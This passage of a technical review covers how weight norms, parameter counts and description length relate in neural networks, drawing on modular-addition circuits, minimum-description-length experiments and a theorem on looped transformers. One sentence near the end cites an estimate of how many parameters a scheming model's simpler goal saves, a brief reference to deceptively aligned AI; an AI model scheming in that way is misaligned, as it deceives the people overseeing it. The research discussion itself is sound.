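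The lookup table has a lower norm than the one-frequency circuit under both measures, even though it has more than 3,000 times as many neurons and uses no rule. It has half as many non-zero weights as the circuit with all 56 frequencies, because each neuron in the table has just three non-zero weights.

A lookup table that stores the answer to every possible question has a cubed L2,3 norm 7.6 times that of the best circuit. The table's cubed norm is proportional to the number of answers it stores, so with fewer than about 1,680 training questions it has a lower norm than the circuit. That number lies between the two critical dataset sizes that Varma and colleagues found for the same p, but this may be a coincidence, since they trained transformers with ordinary weight decay.

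The smallest possible parameter count also depends on the activation function. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove that two neurons are enough if each applies a sine to the sum of its inputs. If the two inputs share weights, the network has 452 weights for p = 113. Sine neurons compute positions on the circle directly, whereas squaring neurons compute them through products.

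### What ordinary weight decay should favor

In practice, people rarely penalize the L2,3 norm. They use ordinary weight decay, usually with ReLU neurons. The same calculation gives a rough prediction for that case. With κ layers of weights, the exponent 2/κ from the earlier sections replaces 2/3, so the penalty for using F frequencies becomes F/g^(2/κ).

| Layers of weights, κ | Five frequencies | All 56 |
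|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.95 | **0.99** |
| 3 | **3.52** | 3.80 |
| 4 | **3.84** | 7.45 |

With one hidden layer, ordinary weight decay should favor using every frequency, as the L2,3 norm does for squaring neurons. In deeper networks, it should favor using fewer. This argument treats each frequency as a separate circuit and ignores that ReLU neurons only approximate the products, so it doesn't determine exactly how many frequencies a network should use.

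Experiments at least support the direction of the prediction. Nanda and colleagues discovered the cosine method in 2023 by analyzing a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which represented each number by angles at a few frequencies. A transformer multiplies more weight matrices together than a network with one hidden layer. When Morwani and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with ordinary weight decay and p = 71, its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. Each neuron's input weights were mostly, but not entirely, at one frequency, which accounted for about 90% of their squared size.

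He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full table for p = 23, and all 11 frequencies appeared. Within each frequency, the waves' shifts were spread evenly around the circle, and the neurons had similar sizes. The trained network kept working when they replaced the ReLU with a square or an absolute value, but its accuracy fell to chance with a cube. This supports using squaring neurons as a model for ReLU ones. A ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the input terms cancel across neurons with evenly spread shifts.

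Their network does not reach the theorem's margin, because it uses the same input weights for both numbers. They prove that such a network with squaring neurons produces a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b modulo p. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer is 11 and the false peaks are at 6 and 16. The network still answers correctly, but the false peaks cut the margin in half.

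### Large margin or chance

An even spread over frequencies doesn't prove that training maximized the margin. He et al. give another explanation, in which frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts with larger waves and better-matched shifts grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. If each of 512 neurons effectively draws one of 11 frequencies at random, all 11 will almost certainly appear, regardless of which frequencies the norm favors.

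He et al. tested the effect of the extra frequencies more directly in a separate experiment. They built 128-neuron networks by hand for p = 23, gave every neuron the same strength, and varied only the number of frequencies the neurons used.

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The number and strength of the neurons stayed the same throughout, so the extra frequencies improved the scores without a larger network. Confining the shifts to a fifth of the circle raised the loss with all 11 frequencies to 4.82, worse than guessing. Because these comparisons hold the network's size fixed, they don't show whether a small circuit with a few frequencies would have a lower norm than a large one with all of them.

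Weight decay affects which neurons survive as well as which frequencies they use. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive how a neuron's waves grow when its weights are small. At each frequency, each of three waves grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while decay shrinks it in proportion to its own height. If all three have height x, then x changes at a rate of Cx² − λx, where C is a constant and λ is the strength of the decay, so the waves grow only if x starts above λ/C. In their experiments, weight decay pushed most neurons towards zero, and the few that grew had one dominant frequency. They trained on 80% of the questions and gave a tenth of those random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorized the training data and failed on new questions. With moderate decay, it learned the rule without memorizing the random labels, and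 with twice as much it didn't learn at all.

The total norm is a poor guide to this process while it is happening. When He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the questions, the network first memorized them. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and test loss fell sharply while the L2 norm was still rising. The norm started to fall only around step 10,000, after most of the improvement. The norm also rose as the network learned the rule in the earlier run with an L1 penalty.

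### Four numbers per neuron

The networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) show how much of the parameter count is redundant. They had 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 30% of the questions for p = 97. Their frequencies were again spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48, but their input weights looked like square waves, which jump between two values, instead of cosines. In hand-built ReLU networks of the same width with random shifts, square input waves gave 98.5% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for cosines. Cosines did better in smaller networks of squaring neurons, so the exact cosines in the theorem are specific to squaring neurons.

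Each neuron in these networks has 291 weights besides its bias. Swaroop replaced these weights with ideal waves of a standard height, so that one frequency and three shifts describe each neuron's weights. This reduces about 74,500 weights to 1,024 numbers. With square input waves and cosine output waves, the resulting network answered 99.92% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 99.98% for the trained network.

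The replacement can recover the rule even from a network that fails. After training with 30% of the labels wrong, the networks answered only 0.4% of the held-out questions correctly. Rebuilding them from their own frequencies and shifts raised this to 95.8%. Rebuilding makes every neuron equally strong and removes everything that doesn't fit a wave, including whatever the network had stored about the wrong labels. A short, nearly correct description of the rule could therefore already be extracted from the weights, even though almost all the network's held-out answers were wrong.

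### The same algorithm on 154 or 254 neurons

Two networks that use the cosine method and have nearly the same norm can differ greatly in how many neurons they use. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, using Adam with an L2 penalty. In one version, they rescaled the first-layer neurons' gradients to the same length without changing their directions.

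The number of neurons a layer uses can be measured by taking the L2 norm of each neuron's outgoing weights, squaring the sum of these norms, and dividing by the sum of their squares. Two neurons count as 2 if their norms are equal, but as 1.6 if their norms are 3 and 1. By this measure, the ordinary network used about 154 of its 256 first-layer neurons, and the rescaled version used about 254.

| | Ordinary gradients | Equalized gradients |
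|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| L2 norm of all weights | 26.10 | 26.65 |
| Average gap to the best wrong answer | 5.02 | 5.15 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first | 62% | 20% |
| Targeted deletions before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |

The norms differ by 2%. If we scale up the first network's weights until its average gap matches the second's, the difference is about 1%, ignoring the effect of biases. The earlier result on ReLU neurons predicts a near tie, because dividing a neuron's output among copies of itself doesn't change the smallest squared L2 norm. Weight decay then penalizes a concentrated circuit and a spread-out one almost equally, so other details of training can determine which one the network learns.

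The size of each neuron's gradient relative to its weight decay matters here. In this version of Adam, the decay term joins the gradient before the optimizer rescales it, so a neuron with a small gradient mostly shrinks. Equalizing the gradients prevents this. Seven other optimizers, including Muon, also left the circuit concentrated in the equivalent of 120 to 157 neurons. An eighth, Nero, which normalizes each neuron separately and uses no weight decay, spread it over the equivalent of about 252. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network to equalized gradients, its circuit spread out within a few hundred passes over the data while its test accuracy stayed above 98%.

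Outgoing weights alone can mislead, since rescaling a ReLU neuron changes them without changing the function. Sager and colleagues removed this problem by also weighting each neuron by its activity. By this measure, the share of the layer in use rose from 34% to 81%, so the difference is real, although the ordinary network is more concentrated than the figure of 154 suggests.

In the ordinary network, Sager and colleagues could delete 62% of the first-layer neurons, starting with the smallest, before test accuracy fell below 90%. In the spread-out network, they could delete only 20%. But the spread-out network was more robust when they deleted the neuron whose loss did the most harm at each step. Its accuracy fell below 50% after 61 deletions, compared with 23 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network's unused neurons also helped it learn subtraction, which took 640 passes over the data,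 compared with 1,540 for the spread-out network and 1,410 for one trained from scratch.

The contrast is larger in wider networks. With 2,048 neurons per layer, the ordinary network used the equivalent of 332 neurons and the spread-out one used 2,046. Removing the smallest neurons until accuracy fell to 95% left 143 in the ordinary network and 1,692 in the spread-out one. The parameter count after pruning therefore depends strongly on the optimizer, even when the norm and the rule are nearly the same.

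The evidence that both networks use the same algorithm is good but incomplete. A sum of cosines fitted to either network's scores answers every held-out question correctly, but it explains only 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's scores and 42% in the spread-out one's. The spread-out network also relies on more frequencies. Keeping only its eight strongest out of 15 leaves it with 86% accuracy, compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

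### One function, several short descriptions

Every exact circuit for modular addition computes the same function from questions to answers, so they all have the same program length. A preference for functions with short programs can explain why a network learns addition instead of storing the answers, but it can't explain why the network uses five frequencies instead of 56, or 254 neurons instead of 154. (The trained networks in the last experiment make a few different mistakes, so for them this is only approximately true.)

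The code length of the weights can distinguish between the circuits, but it doesn't have to rank them in the same order as the parameter count does. A program can generate all 151,200 non-zero weights of the full circuit from the short instruction "use every frequency" and the eight wave patterns that every frequency shares. The circuit with five frequencies has less than a tenth as many weights and needs the same eight patterns, but its program also needs about 22 bits to specify which five of the 56 frequencies to use.

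## How much information a small weight can hold

A single weight could in principle store a whole text in its digits, and neither the norms nor the parameter count would reflect it. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) illustrates this with *War and Peace*. If the novel is written as a string of bits with a binary point in front, the result can be used as one weight. At 8 bits per character, that weight has about 25 million binary digits. Its L0 norm is 1 and its L1 and L2 norms are below 1, as they would be for any other book.

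### Getting the digits out again

A network can use the digits stored in a small weight. For example, a single sine neuron, sin(αx), can do this with one weight α below 1. Suppose the inputs are 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π, and their labels are −, +, + and −. The binary digits of α are 1 for each minus and 0 for each plus, followed by a final 1 that keeps the sines away from zero. This gives α = 0.10011 in binary, or 19/32. Doubling the input moves the binary point one place to the right, and whole turns don't change the sine, so the next digit determines the sign for each input.

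| Input x | αx in turns, without whole turns | sin(αx) |
|---|---|---|
| 2π | 0.594 | −0.56 |
| 4π | 0.188 | 0.92 |
| 8π | 0.375 | 0.71 |
| 16π | 0.750 | −1 |

A thousand labels would need a thousand digits but still only one weight. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the one-parameter family sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension, so it can produce every possible labeling of arbitrarily large sets of inputs. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) shows how to fit any dataset with a single parameter, whose value may have tens of thousands of digits.

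In the example, the thousandth input would be 2⁹⁹⁹ times the first. If the inputs have an ordinary size, the network has to do that amplification itself. A recurrent network can do it with little added norm, by using the same weight to double a stored number at every step. A feedforward network needs larger weights or more layers, and both add to the norm. So using the digits of a weight adds the least norm when the network contains a loop.

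The memorizing networks in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* also rely on high-precision weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they can memorize a million points with roughly 1,000 weights instead of a million, but each weight needs roughly 1,000 bits, so the total number of bits doesn't fall.

### The fraction code, bit by bit

In the code that Abudy and colleagues use, a weight with more digits takes more bits to encode. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) show the encoding of the weight 2/5 in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*.

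1. The first bit gives the sign, with 1 for plus.
2. The numerator follows. Its code is one 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. In binary 2 is 10, so its code is 11010. The 1s at the front tell a decoder where the number ends.
3. The denominator follows in the same form. In binary 5 is 101, so its code is 1110101.

The full weight is 1 11010 1110101, or 13 bits. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, which gives the following lengths.

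| Weight | As a fraction | Squared L2 | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1000/1 | 1,000,000 | 25 |
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | **7** |
| 0.999 | 999/1000 | 0.998 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | **0.0005** | 57 |

The weight 1,000 has by far the largest norm, but it takes less than half as many bits as 0.02234. Shrinking a weight from 1 to 0.999 barely changes its norm but makes its code six times as long. The *War and Peace* weight would take about 100 million bits, because its numerator and denominator each use two bits per digit.

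### Six languages and three ways of training

The experiment on aⁿbⁿ in the first section was part of a larger test, in which Abudy and colleagues compared what different penalties do to a network that already solves its task. The task is to predict the next symbol of a string, and the strings come from six formal languages:

- aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which are equal runs of two or three letters and require one or two counters;
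- Dyck-1, which is balanced brackets and requires a counter, and Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket and requires a stack;
- nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), which also require a stack;
- a toy version of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

For each language, they started with a small recurrent network that gives every possible next symbol its true probability. They built the networks for arithmetic and toy English by hand and took the others from earlier searches. They then continued training in three settings. In the first, a genetic search could change the weights, wiring and activation functions. In the second, it could change only the weights and biases. In the third, gradient descent trained the weights.

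The code-length objective is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. The second term is the usual training loss. Choosing the model with the smallest total is called the minimum description length principle. The other runs instead added an L1 or L2 penalty to the loss. The table shows results for the first setting. Each entry gives the final code length in bits, then the test gap, which is how far the loss on a large set of test strings is above the theoretical minimum.

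| Language | Perfect network | Code-length objective | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | **139**, 0.1% | 460, 0.2% | 600, 11.4% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | **241**, 0.0% | 366, 0.1% | 602, 3.2% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | **113**, 0.1% | 753, 7.5% | 1,140, 10.7% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | **327**, 2.0% | 1,629, 16.1% | 2,248, 21.3% |
| Arithmetic | 967 | **431**, −0.4% | 1,268, 1.0% | 1,200, 1.4% |
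| Toy English | 870 | **414**, 2.0% | 1,215, 12.6% | 1,330, 21.0% |

(The negative gap arises because the test set is finite, so it doesn't mean that the network beats the true probabilities.)

The code-length objective gave the shortest network and the smallest gap in every language, but it didn't always keep the perfect solution. For Dyck-2, it replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that fits the training data slightly worse and has a 2% gap. For toy English, it selected a network that gives zero probability to a symbol that does occur. The test loss would be infinite if Abudy and colleagues had not replaced zeros with a tiny number. L1 and L2 produced this error much more often, including in the L1 network for aⁿbⁿ, where the gap is only 0.2% despite the error.

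The second setting isolates the effect of precision better because its wiring can't grow. Abudy's thesis lists the norms of the final networks, so we can compare the two measures directly for the L2 runs.

| Language | Squared L2, before and after | Code length, before and after | Test gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.0 → 4.4 | 139 → 268 | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 16.4 → 5.8 | 241 → 445 | 0.0% |
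| Dyck-1 | 15.0 → 5.3 | 113 → 408 | 1.2% |
| Dyck-2 | 35.1 → 29.4 | 579 → 1,426 | 11.2% |
| Arithmetic | 54.7 → 17.7 | 967 → 1,553 | 5.1% |
| Toy English | 61.0 → 19.6 | 870 → 1,704 | 39.3% |

In all six languages the norm fell and the code got longer. For aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ the network's predictions hardly changed, so the two networks compute nearly the same function, but the norm and the code length rank them in opposite orders. Compared with the first setting, L2 did much less damage to the predictions for the three languages that only need counters, and more for arithmetic and toy English.

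### Why a norm penalty leaves the perfect network

A training sample rarely matches the true probabilities exactly, so a network can usually lower its training loss a little by fitting chance variation in the sample. Suppose one weight holds the probability that a string ends. The true value is 3/10, but 160 of the 500 such decisions in the sample were endings, a share of 0.32. Changing the weight from 0.3 to 0.32 reduces the total training loss by 0.7 bits and raises squared L2 by only 0.012, so with a penalty strength of 1 it lowers the L2 objective. It raises the code-length objective, because the fraction code uses 21 bits for 8/25 and only 15 for 3/10. If the share were still 0.32 after 50,000 decisions, the change would reduce the training loss by 68 bits, which is enough to lower the code-length objective too.

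The same trade on a larger scale explains the Dyck-1 result in the first setting. The L2 run chose a network with a squared L2 norm of 24.7, compared with 15 for the perfect network. Its loss on the training data is 65 bits lower than the perfect network's, but its code is 1,027 bits longer. The perfect network has both the lower norm and the shorter code, so this result is not an example of a low-norm network with a long description. L2 failed here because its penalty for extra neurons and digits was too small.

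Lan and colleagues show that the penalties also go wrong when the correct solution needs large weights. They study an LSTM, a recurrent network that controls its memory through gates. Each gate passes its input through a sigmoid, a smooth function that approaches 1 for large inputs but never reaches it. To recognize aⁿbⁿ, the network has to count the a's and subtract the b's, so the gate that preserves the count must stay as close to 1 as possible. With an input of 5, the gate is at 0.9933, and the count falls to 51% of its value after 100 steps. In the perfect network that Lan and colleagues built by hand, this gate receives 127, so the count loses about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of its value per step.

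A bias of 127 adds 16,129 to squared L2 and takes 19 bits to write. A value such as 4.937, which training might plausibly produce, adds only 24 but takes 49 bits. (They chose 127 because 128 has one more binary digit and would take 21 bits.)

They compared this network with the trained network that had the lowest loss on validation strings across 3,360 training configurations. The longest training string had n = 21. The trained network was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Its accuracy on strings up to n = 1,500 was 77.3%. The table gives the lowest value of each objective near the two networks, with λ = 0.1 for L1 and L2.

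| Objective | Near the perfect network | Near the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 | 250 | **16.7** |
| With L2 | 37,200 | **42.3** |
| With code length | **3,920** | 5,880 |

Weakening the L1 or L2 penalty would hardly help. The training losses agree to three digits, so even a tiny λ ranks the trained network first under both penalties.

Lan and colleagues also varied the weights of the perfect network along two random directions and calculated each objective on a grid of points. The perfect network had the lowest value when the objective used code length, but with L1 or L2 the lowest point was a different network with worse test accuracy. As they acknowledge, two directions cover very little of the space, so there may be networks elsewhere with a lower total code length and worse predictions.

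### How far the conclusion holds

The experiments start from the perfect solution, so they test whether optimizing an objective preserves that solution, not whether it would find it. Abudy and colleagues chose this design deliberately, since optimizing a good objective should not replace a correct network with a worse one. This is a fair argument against L1 and L2 but a weaker one for code length, because the Dyck-1 network came from an earlier search that minimized code length, so we would expect the same objective to preserve it. The networks are also tiny, and each result comes from a single random seed. Abudy and colleagues acknowledge the limited scale and say that small tasks let them make sure they understood the solutions completely.

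Code length isn't differentiable, so the researchers had to use a genetic search. One could object that L1 and L2 would do better with gradient descent. They reply that gradient descent can't repair a flawed objective, and they meant the third setting to show this. For Dyck-1, gradient descent with an L2 penalty raised the test gap from 0.8% to 4.4% and the code length of the weights from 148 bits to 4,874.

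But without any penalty, the code length rose to 4,876 bits, while the gap rose only to 1.0%. In the other two languages tested this way, the code lengths with L2 and with no penalty were also within 2% of each other. The long codes therefore came from gradient descent itself, which moves every weight to a value with many digits. L2 separately made the predictions worse, probably by shrinking weights that the solution needed to be large, as in the LSTM. The network was not memorizing its sample, because the loss on the training data rose too, by 1.2%.

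The choice of code also matters. Abudy and colleagues defend theirs as matching an intuitive idea of simplicity, in which 1/10 is simple even though its binary expansion never ends. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that no encoding is privileged and that counting parameters is itself a choice of encoding. If every weight took 16 bits, for instance, all networks with the same wiring would have the same code length, and the differences in the second setting would disappear. The direction of those differences depends on using a code that gives round numbers shorter codes, but not on the details of the fraction code.

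Computers store weights at a fixed precision, so no single weight in a real network can hold a novel. Abudy replies that a large network can spread the text over many weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained transformer language models on datasets of increasing size and found that they store at most about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 million parameters could hold 28 million bits, slightly more than *War and Peace* takes at 8 bits per character.

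Most of the digits go unused, however. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which measures stored knowledge and finds about 2 bits per parameter, reports that rounding trained 16-bit weights to 8 bits has a negligible effect, while rounding them to 4 bits cuts the capacity by more than half. Lan and colleagues likewise concede that standard gradient methods would probably not reach weights that hide a long message in their digits. In ordinary training, then, a network hides information mainly by using a few bits in each of very many weights. Extreme precision in single weights matters more for what a norm penalty permits than for what training usually produces. (If every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step, small weights can't carry extra digits at all, which is the setting of Musat's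 theorem in the next section.)

### Description length as a training objective for transformers

If norms are a poor substitute for description length, an alternative is to train on description length directly. This requires a code that isn't arbitrary and an objective that gradient descent can optimize. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems for transformers.

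In a thought experiment, a sender transmits the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a network's weights, then the labels, encoded using the network's predictions. The length of the first part depends on the prior, a probability distribution over weights. Weights with prior probability P take −log₂ P bits. The objective of Abudy and colleagues has this form, with a prior that favors simple fractions. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centered at zero.

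A code is universal if its shortest total message is at most a constant longer than that of any other code of this kind, whatever the dataset. Such a code must be able to express every computable function with a description length within a constant of the function's program length. A transformer of fixed size can't do this, so Shaw and colleagues prove a version of universality for a family of transformers of increasing size.

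1. They construct weights that make a transformer simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program. More layers let it run for more steps, and a longer context gives it more memory.
2. The program sits in a list of trainable vectors placed before the input, one bit per vector. All the other weights stay the same whatever the program is.
3. The prior gives a program of z bits a cost of z bits, plus at most a constant. The shortest total message is therefore at most a constant longer than the best that any program within the same limits of time and memory can achieve.

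We can conclude little about a particular model from the guarantee, because the constant can be large compared with the data and the result applies to the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach.

To get an objective that gradient descent can minimize, Shaw and colleagues replace each weight with a probability distribution and penalize its divergence from the prior. A weight whose exact value matters little can have a broad distribution, which takes few bits because it omits unneeded precision. Groups of weights share a prior, which is a mixture of several bell curves that training adjusts. Weights that cluster around a few values therefore take fewer bits to describe. In the ideal case, the number of bits depends only on how often each value occurs. If 900 of 1,000 weights are 0, 50 are 1 and 50 are −1, they take about 569 bits, not counting the description of the prior. Changing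 the ±1s to ±100s doesn't change that number, but it raises squared L2 from 100 to a million. Shaw and colleagues prove that this trainable objective has the same kind of guarantee, provided the layers share their weights.

They tested it on parity, using 100,000 training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. For comparison, they also compiled a short parity program into transformer weights and started from those.

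| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Training loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | **870** | **0** | **100%** |

All three networks fitted the training strings perfectly. The objective correctly ranks the compiled solution first, by a factor of more than 3,000, but training from random weights doesn't come close to finding it. Listing the 100,000 training labels would take at most 100,000 bits, a small fraction of what the randomly initialized network needs. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent shortened the description of the weights only to 2.4 million bits, and accuracy on longer strings fell to 49.6%.

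*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* had already found that variational objectives of this type give surprisingly poor compression, although they are designed to minimize description length. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network that only has to copy four bits. Their hand-built solution has 28 non-zero weights and biases, each either 20 or −10, which gives a squared L2 norm of 5,200. Its total description length is 99 bits. The best run from random weights also copied every input correctly but ended at 337 bits.

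The prior in the hand-built solution has several narrow peaks, one for each value that the weights take, but in the trained network these peaks had merged into one. Shaw and colleagues suspect that this collapse keeps training from finding short solutions, and suggest looking for optimization methods that prevent it. When the prior is a single bell curve, the number of bits needed to encode a weight grows with its squared distance from the center, so after the collapse the objective behaves much like weight decay.

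## When the smallest norm and the shortest program agree

Musat (May 2026, revised November 2026) proved that norm and description length agree for networks that run in a loop and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step. In the limit of long programs, the smallest norm at which such a network can compute a function depends only on the length of the function's shortest program.

### The theorem

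The network is a transformer that applies the same block of weights repeatedly. Each pass adds a blank symbol to its context, so its memory grows. The network signals when to stop. Every weight is a multiple of a step δ, such as 1/16, and no weight exceeds a fixed maximum.

It is easiest to measure the weights in steps. For L1, we divide each weight's absolute value by δ and add up the results. For squared L2, we square each result before adding, and the theorem allows any other power p ≥ 1 as well. Let N(f) be the smallest total that any network computing f can reach. Then

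N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the program length and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

If the shortest program for f has a million bits, log₂ K(f) is 19.9 and the formula gives about 50,000 steps, or 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size. With δ = 1/16, those weights have an L1 norm of about 3,100 and a squared L2 norm of about 196. A program of two million bits needs about 95,600 steps, so the norm grows almost in proportion to program length.

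The proof converts any low-norm network into a short program and any short program into a low-norm network.

### Writing a network down as a program

Suppose a network has m non-zero weights, each one step in size.

1. Delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight, since it does nothing. At most about m neurons remain.
2. For each neuron, write down how many non-zero incoming weights it has. This takes a fixed number of bits per weight on average.
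3. For each of those weights, write down which neuron it comes from. With about m neurons to choose from, this takes log₂ m bits.
4. Add the sign and size of each weight, which takes a few more bits, and a fixed program that can run any network from such a list.

The total is m log₂ m bits plus a multiple of m. For m = 50,000, the addresses in step 3 take 15.6 bits each, or 780,000 bits. Another four or five bits per weight bring the total to about a million. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long therefore can't have a network with a much lower norm than this, because listing that network's weights would give a shorter program. Using larger weights doesn't change this limit, since a weight of j steps adds at least j to the norm and takes only about j bits to write.

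### Storing a program in the pattern of weights

The other half has to store about log₂ K bits per weight, although a weight's value can hold only a few. Musat stores the information in the positions of the non-zero weights. A 4 by 4 grid with three non-zero weights has 560 possible patterns, enough to store 9 bits. Each of the three weights accounts for 3 bits, although all three have the same value. With 1,000 non-zero weights in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, each accounts for about 11.4 bits.

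The network then has to read its own weights. It keeps two pointers, one for the current row and one for the current column, and reads one entry on each pass. The column pointer moves on every pass, and when it returns to the start, the row pointer moves too. To ignore the other rows, each row i has a neuron that computes

ReLU(W + δr − δ),

where W is the entry in the current column and r is 1 for the current row and 0 for the rest. In the current row the two δ terms cancel and the neuron outputs W. In any other row it outputs ReLU(W − δ), which is 0 because W is either 0 or δ.

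The network copies what it reads into its context. A fixed set of additional weights, the interpreter, then decodes and runs the program. The interpreter's norm is the same for every program, so it becomes negligible as programs get longer.

### How far a million bits is from the limit

The construction approaches the limit slowly. In Musat's construction, a b-by-b grid with k non-zero entries needs up to k + 11b + 10 non-zero weights, because the pointers need weights for every row and column. A larger grid stores more bits per non-zero entry but needs a larger reader. The paper's rule for choosing b works well for enormous programs, but for a million-bit program it gives about 375,000 stored weights. A grid about 4,200 wide with about 115,000 non-zero entries is better. Including the reader, it needs about 160,000 weights, roughly three times the 50,000 the formula gives, and reading it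 takes over 17 million passes. At a billion bits, the best grid still needs about 2.3 times as many weights as the formula gives.

These counts are for a step size of 1. The reader has some weights of size 1 at any step size, and at δ = 1/16 each adds 256 to the squared L2 norm measured in steps. A more efficient design might get closer to the limit. The figure of 50,000 is best read as the leading term of an estimate, and the minimum for a given function could be well above or below it.

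### Why L1 and L2 give the same answer

In the linear model, minimizing the L2 norm spread a weight over as many copies of a feature as were available. A fixed step δ between weight values limits this. If δ = 1/16, a weight of 1 can split into at most 16 pieces.

| How a total weight of 1 is divided | L0 | L1, in steps | Squared L2, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | **1** | **16** | 256 |
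| Four weights of 1/4 | 4 | **16** | 64 |
| Sixteen weights of 1/16 | 16 | **16** | **16** |

The fixed step limits spreading, but replacing one weight with sixteen can still lower the L2 norm. The norms converge because the lowest-norm networks for long programs consist almost entirely of one-step weights, and a one-step weight adds exactly 1 to all three columns. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to squared L2, so the network with the smallest squared L2 norm has at most about K/log₂ K non-zero weights. No network for the same function can have many fewer, because the address-counting argument also applies to L0. In the limit, the lowest-L2 network therefore also has close to the smallest possible parameter count.

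A fixed step also means that memorizing random labels takes a large norm in any number of dimensions, whereas with weights of any size the norm needed fell as the number of dimensions grew. When n is large, a network that reproduces n random labels needs at least about n/log₂ n steps, since a network with fewer steps would compress random bits. For 100,000 labels, that is about 6,000 steps. A short rule's norm stays fixed as the dataset grows, so there is again a critical dataset size beyond which the rule has the lower norm.

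### Weight decay as a compressor

Because of the logarithm in the theorem, a norm penalty penalizes long programs slightly too little. Musat corrects this by adjusting the strength of the penalty. Suppose the shortest possible description of a dataset, counting both the program and the data encoded with its help, takes a million bits. Then the penalty should be about 20 bits per step. A million-bit program corresponds to 50,000 steps, so its total penalty is 50,000 × 20, or a million bits, which matches its length.

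Musat proves that with the strength set this way, the network with the lowest penalized loss compresses the data as well as the best program, up to a ratio that approaches 1. Setting the strength requires only a rough guess of the best description's length. If the guess is ten times too large, the penalty rises from 19.9 to 23.3 bits per step, and the relative error shrinks as the task grows. Shaw and colleagues reached a similar guarantee for transformers by designing a special code for the weights, whereas Musat uses an ordinary norm.

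The theorem also gives a bound on test error that doesn't depend on the network's size. If a network with a norm of m steps fits n random examples perfectly, then with high probability its error rate is at most about (m log₂ m + Cm)/n, where C is an unspecified constant. For m = 1,000 and a million examples, the first term contributes about 1%.

### What the theorem leaves open

A ratio that approaches 1 can't be used to rank functions whose programs are nearly the same length. By the formula, programs of 1,000,000 and 1,000,050 bits differ by about two steps out of 50,000, far less than the formula's error at that size. Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer's simpler goal saves about 50 parameters is a similarly small difference.

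The theorem also puts no limit on running time or memory. Most current language models have a fixed number of layers, although they can also loop by writing out intermediate text and reading it back. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped designs that can run any program and have fixed-precision weights, but has proved it only for this design.

The result concerns the smallest norm that exists, which training may not find. No procedure can compute that minimum for every function, because such a procedure would also estimate program length, which cannot be computed even approximately. In the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues, training did not find the known short solution.

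Musat also asked whether random small weights behave like random short programs, and the answer so far is mostly no. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow without limit.

- If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a low-norm network falls to zero.
- If that number stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. To output a symbol, a network needs some neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output signal. With 100 expected non-zero weights among a billion, the chance that the network ever outputs a symbol or halts is at most 0.00002.

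The result is partial because networks of the first kind might still be biased towards short programs in some other way. But the theorem about minimum norms doesn't by itself show that low-norm networks are common or that a random search would find them.

### Circuits instead of programs

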